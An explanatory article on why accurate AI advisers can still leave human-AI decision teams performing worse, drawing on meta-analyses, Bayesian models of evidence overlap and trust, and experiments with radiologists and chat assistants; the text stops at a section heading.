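# How accurate AI advice can still make human-AI teams perform worse

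## What counts as worse, and the argument that accurate advice must help

In AI-assisted decision-making, a system gives a prediction, warning or recommendation, and a person decides what to do with it. For example, radiologists read scans that software has already marked, and recruiters review applicants that a program has ranked. Developers usually judge these systems by how often they are right. But even when a system is right more often than the people it advises, their decisions, or the results of those decisions, can stay the same or get worse.

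For example, in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) studied 6,030 patients in six American hospitals who had a sudden fall in kidney function, which hospital staff often miss. They randomly assigned the patients to usual care or to care with a pop-up alert that applied the standard blood-test definition of the condition. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the patients with alerts had got worse, gone on dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of the others, and in the two non-teaching hospitals 15.6% of the patients with alerts had died, compared with 8.6% of those without.

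The program behind those alerts is an *adviser*, an AI system or automated rule that gives a prediction, warning or recommendation to a person who makes the decision. The person and the adviser form the *team*, and the person's final decisions count as the team's. The *unaided person* is the same kind of decision-maker working without the adviser.

"Worse" can mean two things. A team has a *loss against the unaided person* when it does worse than people did without the adviser. It has a *loss against the AI alone* when it does worse than it would have done by always following the adviser.

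Suppose a person working alone gets 75% of cases right, the AI gets 90% right, and the team gets 82% right. Over 1,000 cases, the person makes 250 errors, the AI 100, and the team 180. Giving the person the AI's advice resulted in 70 fewer errors than the person made alone, but leaving the final decision to the person resulted in 80 more than the AI made alone. If the team had scored 72%, it would have done worse than both. Which comparison matters depends on the alternatives. A court that isn't allowed to let a program set bail has little use for the comparison with the AI alone, but a firm that could automate the task entirely has good reason to consider it.

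### Accurate output, accurate decisions and good outcomes

The usual measures of an adviser describe its output before anyone has acted on it. For example, a program might screen 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease, and flag 80 of the sick patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones. Its *sensitivity*, the share of real cases that it flags, is 80%. Its *specificity*, the share of non-cases that it does not flag, is 90%. Its accuracy is 89%, slightly less than the 90% it would score by flagging no one, so accuracy alone means little when the condition is rare.

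Many advisers produce a probability, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a warning. A lower threshold catches more cases but also flags more healthy people. The *AUC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the model ranks a random case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Calibration* is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 of them have the disease.

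A model can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in a test on 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change the AUC, but surgeons who followed the reduced probabilities would withhold advanced surgery from women at extremely high risk of cancer.

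Van Calster and colleagues say that good figures on both measures still do not establish that a model should guide decisions. Neither measure accounts for how much harm each kind of error does. For instance, a 10% threshold for advanced ovarian surgery means accepting up to nine unneeded operations for each needed one, which is a medical judgement that the AUC does not reflect. They recommend adding a measure of clinical utility that weights errors by the harm they do. This is an improvement, but analysts who compute it from the model's output alone assume that doctors will act as the threshold implies.

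Accurate decisions are also different from good outcomes, such as fewer deaths, lower costs or less time spent. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined a kidney alert with recommended care steps in a trial of 2,208 patients. Doctors diagnosed the injury and intervened more often, but the patients did no better. Across 13 studies, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, linked alerts to less progression of the injury but not to lower mortality. A team can also improve on one measure and not another, for example by reaching equally accurate decisions in half the time. If one measure improves and another gets worse, someone has to decide how much each is worth.

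### What experiments find on average

The broadest evidence on the two comparisons is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the team on the same task. Many experiments had several conditions, so the data contain 370 effect sizes. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of them before chat assistants were in wide use.

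Their unit is Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. The division makes it possible to average results measured in different units. If the standard deviation of participants' accuracy is 10 percentage points, a g of -0.23 is a deficit of 2.3 points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

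Teams did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, with an average g of -0.23 (-0.39 to -0.07). The AI was better alone in 249 of the results and the person in the other 121. The second average therefore mixes losses against the AI with comparisons against the unaided person, which makes the breakdown by Vaccaro and colleagues more informative.

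| Results included | Effect sizes | Team against the better of the two | Team against people alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 370 | -0.23 | +0.64 |
| AI better alone | 249 | -0.54 | +0.74 |
| Person better alone | 121 | +0.46 | +0.40 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | -0.27 | +0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | +0.52 |

Where the AI was the better of the two, teams fell between their members, as in the 75-82-90 example. Where the person was better, the team on average beat both. (The two figures in that row describe the same comparison and differ only because they come from different regressions; models fitted to those 121 results alone give 0.39 for both.)

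So human-AI teams in these experiments don't typically do worse than the unaided person, but it does happen. In one experiment, people's summaries scored 5.8 out of 7 when they wrote them alone and 5.5 when they edited an AI's draft. Results also vary enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor predictor of how any particular system will perform.

In one set of experiments in the collection, the AI was 73% accurate on each of several tasks, which used the same interface and pool of participants. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team scored 69%, four points below the AI. In classifying images of birds, people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%, well above both people alone and the AI. The AI's accuracy cannot explain the difference because it was the same on both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are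 also better at judging when to trust the AI on it. Their data fit this hypothesis but do not test it.

The finding that results differ by type of task is less certain. In decision tasks participants choose among options or give a number, and in creation tasks they produce something open-ended, such as a text. The difference between the two is statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks is not distinguishable from zero and is estimated from only 34 effect sizes. Teams on creation tasks also beat the AI alone by 1.07 but people alone by only 0.52, so the AI seems to have been weaker than people on most of these tasks. Some of the apparent advantage of creation tasks may therefore come from people being better than the AI at them.

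The 0.64 is probably too high, because statistical tests for publication bias suggest that studies in which the AI helped people were more likely to be published. But average accuracy can undervalue the person. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a referee of an early version of the paper objected that institutions keep people in high-stakes decisions to catch rare and very serious errors, which a comparison of averages does not capture. The published paper acknowledges this and recommends that researchers report time, money and the consequences of different errors.

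The pattern persists with newer AI. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and code peer-reviewed experiments with generative AI, which produces text or images. By October 2026 they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on much less data, because only 54 experiments had measured the AI alone. Peer review is also slow, so many of these experiments used models well behind those of late 2026.

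There are clear exceptions. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from 2024) got 71%, and people conversing with GPT-4o did better than either. The paper applied the same analysis to older experiments in which 1,621 people saw the AI's answer and an explanation but could not reply. Those teams also beat both members on average, but they did worse than unaided people on every item that the AI got wrong. Such an overall gain depends on how often the AI errs, and it can shrink or vanish when the same AI is used on harder cases.

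The design of the experiments may account for some of the losses. Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalyzed all 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and recorded what opportunities participants had to learn (*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, 2026). The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether participants' answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with such feedback. Compared with the person or AI alone, whichever did better, teams had an average effect size of 0.12 with feedback and -0.17 without it, but neither figure is clearly different from zero.

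The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its advice, with an average effect of 0.30 with feedback and -0.31 without. An explanation may help mainly when people can check it against what happened. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The figure of 0.30 rests on 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback while holding the rest constant, so other differences between them could explain the contrast. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that do vary feedback. Even if feedback does help, it won't be available everywhere. A doctor who sends a patient home may never hear whether the AI's warning was correct, and people learn little from late or noisy feedback.

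### The argument in seven premises

Organisations have adopted advisers because they expected them to help. Wilson and colleagues write that many American health systems and the British National Health Service introduced alerts for kidney injury on the assumption that staff who recognised the injury more often would treat it better and that patients would benefit. In MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a press release about the meta-analysis, Michelle Vaccaro describes a "prevailing assumption that integrating AI into a process will always help performance".

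There is a respectable argument behind the expectation. Nobody has to take advice. A person who is right 75% of the time and receives advice that is right 90% of the time can ignore it and still score 75%, or follow it every time and score 90%. If the person can also recognise some of the adviser's errors, the team will score higher than 90%. A sensible person should therefore never end up below either baseline, and better decisions should lead to better results. For that conclusion to hold in a real workplace, all of the following have to be true:

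1. The person weighs the advice correctly, giving it as much influence as it deserves beside what the person already knows.
2. The person notices when the advice is wrong, and does not reject it when it is right.
3. The person keeps contributing the same effort and skill as before the adviser arrived.
4. The person has attention for the advice, and reading it does not crowd out more important work.
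5. The person has a useful action to take, one that leaves the patient, client or defendant better off.
6. The organisation otherwise stays the same, including its staffing, its order of work and its division of responsibility.
7. Any harm would show in the accuracy figures, so that an adviser whose figures remain good is doing no damage.

If a premise is false, accurate advice is no longer guaranteed to help, but the team will not necessarily do worse. Whether it does, and compared with which baseline, is an empirical question that the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis can only partly answer. Berger and colleagues found that all 370 effect sizes came from laboratory or online settings in which participants had a single task. Such experiments can show whether people weigh advice well and catch its errors, but they show much less about what happens when a nurse has forty other alerts,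 a treatment does not work, or a department cuts staff after buying the software. The next seven sections each test one premise, in the order listed.

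## How people combine advice with their own evidence

The first premise is that a person gives advice as much influence as it deserves. This is hard to do because the right amount depends on what the person already knows. An AI's opinion based on a blood test deserves less weight from a doctor who has already studied that test than from one who hasn't seen the result.

### Why more evidence cannot hurt a perfect reasoner

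If a doctor combined evidence perfectly, an AI's estimate might mislead them about one patient but could not lower their accuracy over many, because they would change a decision only when the change made it more likely to be right. So if an AI's estimates make a real doctor less accurate, and reading them takes no time or attention, the doctor must be combining them poorly with the other evidence.

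*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) splits the effect of AI advice into two parts. The *marginal value* is what a perfect reasoner would gain by adding the AI's information to what the person already knows, and it is never negative. The *behavioural penalty* is what the person loses by imperfectly combining the AI's information with their own. The team does worse than the unaided person when the penalty exceeds the marginal value.

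An AI's marginal value depends on what it adds to a person's own evidence, as well as on how accurate it is. A highly accurate AI that only repeats what a doctor already knows adds nothing. An AI can also be more useful in combination with a doctor than alone. Amin and colleagues give the example of a very rare disease for which neither the doctor's evidence nor the AI's is strong enough by itself to justify treatment, but the combined evidence is.

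Perfect reasoning also takes knowledge that people seldom have. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider two or more perfectly calibrated predictors and a fixed rule that turns their probabilities into a yes or a no. They call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the *least* accurate predictor, whatever the cases look like. They prove that any rule meeting even this low standard essentially follows the same predictor every time. The only real exception is when a predictor gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

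An invented example with 100 patients shows how sensible rules fail:

| Doctor's probability | AI's probability | Patients | Patients who are ill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 20% | 15 | 15 |
| 20% | 60% | 15 | 15 |
| 20% | 20% | 60 | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | 10 | 0 |

Suppose a doctor and an AI each estimate the probability that each of 100 patients is ill. Each gives 60% to 25 patients, of whom 15 are ill, and 20% to the other 75, of whom 15 are also ill, so both are calibrated. If each answers yes above 50%, each gets 75 patients right. They disagree on 30 patients, all of whom are ill. If the team averages the two probabilities, it gets 40% for these patients and answers no. Going with whoever is more confident gives the same answers, because 20% is further from 50% than 60% is. Either rule gets only 60 patients right, 15 fewer than the doctor or the AI alone.

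The theorem rules out a guarantee for rules that use only the current probabilities. It does not imply that real teams usually lose, and the example is contrived. Peng and colleagues point out that combining predictions works well when the predictors err independently, or when someone has learned from past cases how their predictions are related. In the example, anyone with a record of past cases would notice that patients are ill exactly when the doctor and the AI disagree, and could diagnose all 100 correctly. The exception for certainty also suggests a safe way to work, in which one party makes all the decisions and the other overrides only errors it is certain about. The certainty has to be real, because even a calibrated 95% may be far off in the cases where the other party disagrees.

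People can also use more than a probability, such as the wording of an answer or the reasons given for it. In a question-answering experiment in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AI systems got 81.7% of questions right. The people alone got slightly more than a third right, and always picking the best AI for each question would have gotten only about three quarters right.

### A model of overlap and trust

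Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out when imperfect combining does harm. They consider a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely at the start. The evidence consists of many small cues, of which the person sees some and the AI sees some. Four quantities then determine how well the team does:

- *Capability* measures how much evidence the person or the AI has. Each has its own value.
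- *Overlap* is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. At 0.9, only a tenth of what the AI offers is new.
- *Awareness* is how far the person allows for the overlap, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully).
- *Trust* multiplies the weight that the person gives to the AI's evidence. At 1 the person applies no discount, and at 0.5 the person halves the weight.

Zero awareness is *correlation neglect*, treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they partly repeat each other. Suppose a doctor starts from even odds. A blood test favours disease by 3 to 1 and a physical examination favours health by 4 to 1, so the combined odds of disease are 3 to 4, or a 43% chance. An AI given only the blood test result puts the odds of disease at 3 to 1. If the doctor treats this as new evidence, they multiply their odds by three again and get 9 to 4, or 69%. Counting the blood test twice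 has changed the diagnosis from healthy to diseased.

In the model, the person and the AI each express their evidence as log-odds, the logarithm of the odds in favour of yes, because the log-odds from independent cues simply add up. A person with capability h who works alone is right with probability Φ(√(h/2)). Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A capability of 1 therefore means 76.0% accuracy. If the person multiplies their own log-odds by u and the AI's by v, adds the two and answers yes when the sum is positive, the team's accuracy is

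Φ( (uh + va) / √(2(u²h + v²a + 2uvλa)) )

where a is the AI's capability and λ is the overlap. The top of the fraction is how strongly the weighted evidence points to the right answer on average, and the bottom is how much it varies by chance. The last term under the root is there because a misleading cue that both have seen pushes both in the same wrong direction.

A perfect reasoner gives their own evidence the weight u = (h − λa)/(h − λ²a) and the AI's advice the weight v = h(1 − λ)/(h − λ²a), where h and a are the human's and the AI's capabilities and λ is the overlap in their evidence. When the two capabilities are equal, both weights are 1/(1 + λ), which falls from 1 with no overlap to 1/2 with complete overlap. Someone who is only partly aware of the overlap uses a smaller number in place of λ. To account for trust, we multiply v by the person's level of trust, β. Someone who ignores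 the overlap completely therefore has u = 1 and v = β.

For such a person, Kong and colleagues derive three regions:

- **The person alone does best** when the AI's capability is below h(β + 2λ − 2)/β. If β + 2λ is 2 or less, this region does not exist, and any informative AI helps.
- **The AI alone does best** when its capability is above h(2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ))/(4βλ).
- **The team does best** between the two limits.

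The table compares two AIs advising a person who has capability 1 and ignores any overlap between what the AI knows and what they know. The weak AI mostly repeats what the person knows, while the strong AI mostly adds something new. The person fully trusts the weak AI but gives the strong one a trust of only 0.285, the value Kong and colleagues estimate from real users.

| | Weak, redundant AI | Strong, mostly new AI |
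| --- | --- | --- |
| AI capability | 0.5 | 4 |
| Overlap | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Trust | 1 | 0.285 |
| Unaided person | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| AI alone | 69.1% | 92.1% |
| Team | 75.3% | 88.8% |
| Perfect reasoner with the same AI | 76.1% | 93.0% |

With the weak AI, the team makes about 7 more errors per 1,000 cases than the unaided person. Double-counting causes all of these extra errors, though even a perfect reasoner would gain only 0.1 percentage points from the weak AI's advice. With the strong AI, the team easily beats the unaided person but scores more than four percentage points below a perfect reasoner, almost entirely because the person trusts the AI too little. If the person trusted the strong AI fully but kept double-counting, the team would score 92.9%, better than the AI alone.

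Double-counting therefore does the most harm when the adviser is weak and redundant, though even then the harm here is small. Under the formula, a person with capability 1 and full trust never scores more than about 1.3 points below their unaided score. Excessive trust increases the loss. At a trust of 3, the team with the weak AI would score 73.1%. Low trust protects against a weak adviser but makes poor use of a strong one. At a trust of 0.285, the team with the weak AI would score 76.1%, about as well as a perfect reasoner. The right level of trust for someone who ignores overlap therefore depends on the adviser.

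A more capable AI can also make the team less accurate. With an overlap of 0.9 and full trust, an AI with almost no capability does almost no harm, because its log-odds stay close to zero and rarely change a decision. As its capability rises to about 0.3, the team's accuracy falls to 75.1%. The team's accuracy recovers to the unaided person's 76.0% only when the AI's capability reaches 0.8, and once that capability exceeds 1.07, the AI is more accurate alone. So the team is the best choice only if the AI's own accuracy is between about 73.6% and 76.8%. With an overlap of 0.1 and full trust, the team remains the best choice until the AI's accuracy reaches about 95.6%.

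Making an AI more capable doesn't necessarily reduce its overlap with the person's evidence. If a larger AI samples more cues at random from the same pool, the expected overlap stays equal to the person's share of the pool. Kong and colleagues suggest training AI to supply what people miss, which can improve the team's performance even if the AI's own accuracy stays the same.

### Estimates from ChatBench

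To apply the model, researchers need results for people alone, the AI alone and the team on the same questions. For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) collected such data by turning 396 mathematics, physics and moral reasoning questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of language models, into conversations between people and AI. They found that an AI's accuracy when working alone did not predict the accuracy of the people who used it.

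Kong and colleagues analysed the part of the data in which people first answered alone and stated their confidence, then talked to the AI and answered again. They kept the 2,199 pairs of answers in which the AI had recommended a definite option. Accuracy rose from 61.2% when people answered alone to 82.4% after they talked to the AI.

People using GPT-4o did worse than the model alone, scoring 85.1% while its recommendations were right 88.4% of the time. In 89 of 1,160 cases the AI was right and the person's final answer was wrong, and in 51 cases the person was right and the AI was wrong. With Llama-3.1-8b, a smaller model from Meta, people scored 79.5% and the AI 78.7%, which is not a statistically significant difference. People responded similarly to the two models when the recommendations were right, and also when they were wrong, so the larger loss with GPT-4o came mainly from its greater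 capability.

Riedl and Weidmann found no such loss with GPT-4o on questions from the same three subjects, but in their study GPT-4o alone scored only 71%. The choice of cases may explain much of the difference. Kong and colleagues dropped 685 of 2,884 pairs because the AI had not picked an option, which left people no answer to follow. Whether a team beats the AI alone can depend on how a study scores AI responses that give no clear answer.

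The trust of 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.246 to 0.322) means that people gave the AI's evidence a little over a quarter of the weight it should get under the model. As a check, Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose between the person's answer and the AI's, based on the person's confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on that question. When the two disagreed, the rule chose GPT-4o's answer 92% of the time, while people chose it 70% of the time. The rule would have raised the team's score with GPT-4o from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama, it would have lowered the score by 1.4 points, probably because people who read the AI's answer could spot faults that the rule didn't take into account.

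The 0.285 figure probably overstates how badly people reasoned. The model assumes that the AI tells the person exactly how strong its evidence is. But Kong and colleagues measured that strength by having the AI answer each question up to 50 times, while the people in the experiment saw only one conversation. For 62% of the observations, the AI was right every time or wrong every time, which the analysis treats as near-certainty. People who could not see the repeated answers had good reason to be more cautious, so the low estimate reflects missing information as well as misplaced distrust.

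The evidence on overlap is weaker. Kong and colleagues' preferred method gives an overlap of 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, with about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and none in moral reasoning. Their other method gives 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama, reversing their order. The estimates of awareness also differ, at 0.315 and 1. Both methods give low estimates of trust, but the ChatBench data are not enough to determine how much people double-count.

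### Radiologists reading the same X-ray as an AI

Overlap should matter more in radiology, where the person and the AI look at the same image. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The researchers always showed the X-ray, but varied whether they also showed predictions from CheXpert, an AI trained on about 224,000 X-rays, and whether they showed the patient's clinical history. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which CheXpert uses.

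The experiment used three designs to offset one another's weaknesses. In the first, 159 radiologists read different patients under each of the four conditions, so that memory of a patient could not affect the results. In the second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The repeated readings show how the AI's prediction changed a radiologist's view of a given patient.

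Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the averaged judgement of five experienced chest radiologists. By that standard, the AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the participants. A statistical formula that combined the AI's prediction with the radiologist's reached 0.88, so using both could improve accuracy.

When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their own probability estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not significantly improve on average. Seeing clinical history did reduce the average gap between their estimates and the experts' verdict, by 4%. Paying the radiologists for accuracy did not significantly change the results, and neither did defining the experts' verdict in several other ways.

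Gains and losses cancel out in the average. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when it gave a mid-range probability. They also did worse with it when they themselves had been confident that a condition was absent. A perfect reasoner would not lose accuracy in any of these groups of cases.

Agarwal and colleagues identify two errors in how the radiologists updated their beliefs. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, an estimated 0.26 compared with 0.88 for their own. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen in the X-ray. Underweighting alone cannot explain the harm, because a person who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth, but ignoring that both judgments rely on the same image can move a person in the wrong direction.

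Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition and the AI gives this patient a 30% chance of having it. Taken alone, that is evidence for the condition. But a radiologist who has already noticed a suspicious shadow might expect an AI looking at the same shadow to give 60%, so 30% should make that radiologist less worried. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the participants instead raised their own estimates on average, where a perfect reasoner would have lowered them.

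Agarwal and colleagues tested this explanation by grouping the readings according to how ignoring the overlap should affect them. The change is how much the gap between the radiologist's probability and the experts' verdict grew or shrank, on a scale from 0 to 1, so a negative number is an improvement.

| Expected effect of ignoring overlap | Share of readings | Change in the gap with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
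| Moves in the right direction, without going too far | 25.1% | -0.095 |
| Moves in the right direction, but may go too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Moves in the wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The pattern fits, and the weighted average of the three changes is close to zero. This is still an inference from a statistical model of the radiologists' beliefs, because nobody can directly observe what a radiologist learned from an image.

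The absence of an average gain is also roughly what Kong and colleagues' model predicts. In the model's basic form, an AI that is more capable than the person always helps at least slightly. But with an overlap of 0.9, a trust of 0.26 and an AI slightly better than the person (capability 1.1 against 1), the improvement is less than half a percentage point, which an experiment could easily miss. Kong and colleagues also show that when one answer is more common than the other, as is usual in diagnosis, the range of conditions under which advice does harm can only grow.

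### Assigning each case to a person or to the AI

If people combine evidence this badly, an organisation can stop asking them to do it. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if a program used the AI's prediction to send each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who sees the prediction. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per case and varied the cost of missing a condition.

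For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI would handle almost every case if a miss cost less than $100. If misses were very costly, radiologists would handle 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. Assigning cases to minimize the loss from errors would also save $4.90 per case in radiologists' time, compared with having a radiologist read every case. Very few cases would go to a radiologist with the AI's help, but many more would if radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own evidence perfectly.

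This approach meets the requirement that Peng and colleagues set, because it relies on records of how the AI and the radiologists performed on the same patients. A hospital without such records could not copy it safely. The calculation also treats one medical condition at a time, although an X-ray can show several. Radiologists might read cases differently if they knew they were getting only the ones the AI was unsure about. Agarwal and colleagues leave that question open and caution that the result may not carry over to generative AI.

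The weight people give to advice can also change with experience, which would change the best assignment. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. Patient mortality did not change. The radiologists may have learned that the AI deserved more weight, or they may have become used to agreeing with it, and we can't tell which from the rejection rate alone.

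## Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

*Over-reliance* is accepting wrong advice, and *under-reliance* is rejecting right advice. The same person can do both. When people start rejecting less of an AI's advice, as the radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study did, they may be under-relying less or over-relying more.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it. It is one cause of over-reliance, but a doctor who carefully checks an AI's wrong diagnosis and accepts it because it seems convincing is also over-relying on the AI.

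### The break-even condition

Suppose a person and an AI separately answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the person then sees the AI's answers.

| Who is right at first | Cases | Effect of switching to the AI's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 800 | None, because they already agree |
| Only the AI | 120 | A useful correction |
| Only the person | 50 | A harmful correction |
| Neither | 30 | None, because they already agree |

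Alone, the person gets 850 right and the AI 920. If the person never abandons an answer that the AI confirms, the advice matters only in the 170 cases where they disagree. Let p be the share of useful corrections that the person accepts, and q the share of harmful ones. The team then gets

800 + 120p + 50(1 − q)

cases right. It beats the unaided person only if 120p is greater than 50q, which means that p must be more than about 0.42 times q. It beats the AI alone only if 50(1 − q) is greater than 120(1 − p), so that the person saves more cases by rejecting wrong advice than they lose by rejecting right advice.

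| How the person responds | p | q | Final answers that match the AI's | Right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores all advice | 0 | 0 | 830 | 850 |
| Follows all advice | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 920 |
| Tosses a coin at each disagreement | 0.5 | 0.5 | 915 | 885 |
| Accepts mostly harmful corrections | 0.3 | 0.8 | 906 | 846 |
| Accepts only useful corrections | 0.63 | 0 | 906 | 926 |

The person who accepts 30% of the useful corrections and 80% of the harmful ones ends up with 846 right answers, four fewer than without the AI. Deciding by coin toss would add 35 right answers, because most of the corrections are useful. When the AI is more accurate than the person, the person has to be much worse than chance at choosing which corrections to accept for the advice to reduce their accuracy.

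The last two people in the table both agree with the AI in 906 cases, yet one does worse than the unaided person and the other does better than the AI. The overall agreement rate therefore doesn't measure over-reliance or under-reliance. It doesn't measure automation bias either, because 830 of the agreements would have happened without any advice. Some researchers instead use the *switch fraction*, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how often people change their first answer to adopt the AI's. This excludes cases where the person already agreed with the AI, but it still doesn't distinguish these two people, because both switch in 76 of 170 disagreements.

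In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) propose two measures instead of one. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of useful corrections that people accept (p), and *relative self-reliance* is the share of harmful corrections that they reject (1 − q). Both require people to answer before seeing the advice, because otherwise nobody knows what they would have said without it.

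Signal detection theory uses p and q to measure *discrimination* and *bias*. Discrimination is z(p) − z(q), where z is the inverse of the function Φ from the previous section. It is zero for someone who accepts useful and harmful corrections equally often, and rises as the person gets better at telling them apart. Bias is −½(z(p) + z(q)), and a positive value means that the person tends to reject advice whatever its quality. A change that only makes people more willing to accept advice lowers bias and leaves discrimination unchanged.

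### How well people tell right advice from wrong

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest set of figures, combining ten datasets with 41,809 decisions about skin cancer, colonoscopies, fake videos, rearrests and other matters. People switched to the AI's answer in 34% of cases where the AI was right and their first answer was wrong, and in 20% of cases where the AI was wrong and their first answer was right. This gives a discrimination of about 0.43, which is better than chance but poor, and shows a clear bias towards keeping one's own answer.

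At those rates, the team in the example would get 881 cases right. That is 31 more than the unaided person, but 39 fewer than the AI and slightly fewer than the coin toss. Under-reliance causes most of the loss, since people reject 79 useful corrections and accept only 10 harmful ones.

The result changes if the AI is less accurate than the person. If the two groups are swapped, so that only the AI is right in 50 cases and only the person is right in 120, the unaided person gets 920 right and a team with the same p and q gets 913. So people with an ordinary ability to tell right advice from wrong can do worse with the AI than without it if the AI is less accurate than they are on the cases at hand. That can be true even of an AI that is more accurate overall, for example if a hospital uses it in a ward where it performs badly. But teams in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues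 gained on average even where the person was more accurate, so those people must have been better at telling right advice from wrong.

Losses against the AI alone are much easier to find. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 cars with advice from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. The researchers chose the cars so that exactly 75% of the advice was correct. People overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all cases and wrong advice in 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%.

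There were only two possible answers, so anyone who overrode wrong advice was automatically right. The team's accuracy was therefore 75 − 20.8 + 9.7 = 63.9%, about 11 points below the AI's. People had some ability to spot errors, since they overrode 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice. But with three correct recommendations for every wrong one, overriding raises the team's accuracy only if people are more than three times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one, and they were 1.4 times as likely. No group judged the cars without advice, so we can't tell from this study whether people did better or worse with the AI than they would have alone.

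*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people answered questions without AI help. The questions covered long texts, specialist knowledge, logic and whether an AI in a transcript was behaving deceptively. The study used the 122 test questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was least confident, which are the ones an organisation would most want a human to check. Some participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

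| | Questions | People alone | People shown the AI's two answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI right | 46 | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI wrong | 76 | 19.3% | 24.6% |
| All | 122 | 28.4% | 38.3% |

The advice clearly helped on questions the AI got right, but the smaller gain on the other questions was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. They ended up about as accurate as the AI, which scored 37.7%, and much more accurate than unaided people. The advice did little, however, to make them useful as a check on the AI.

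People who are unsure can also decline to answer and ask someone else, an option the formula leaves out. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people are less willing to admit ignorance after receiving AI advice, even if the advice is wrong. Paying them for accuracy made them override the AI more often and improved their accuracy, but they still admitted ignorance less often than people who received no AI advice.

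### Physicians and a misleading classification

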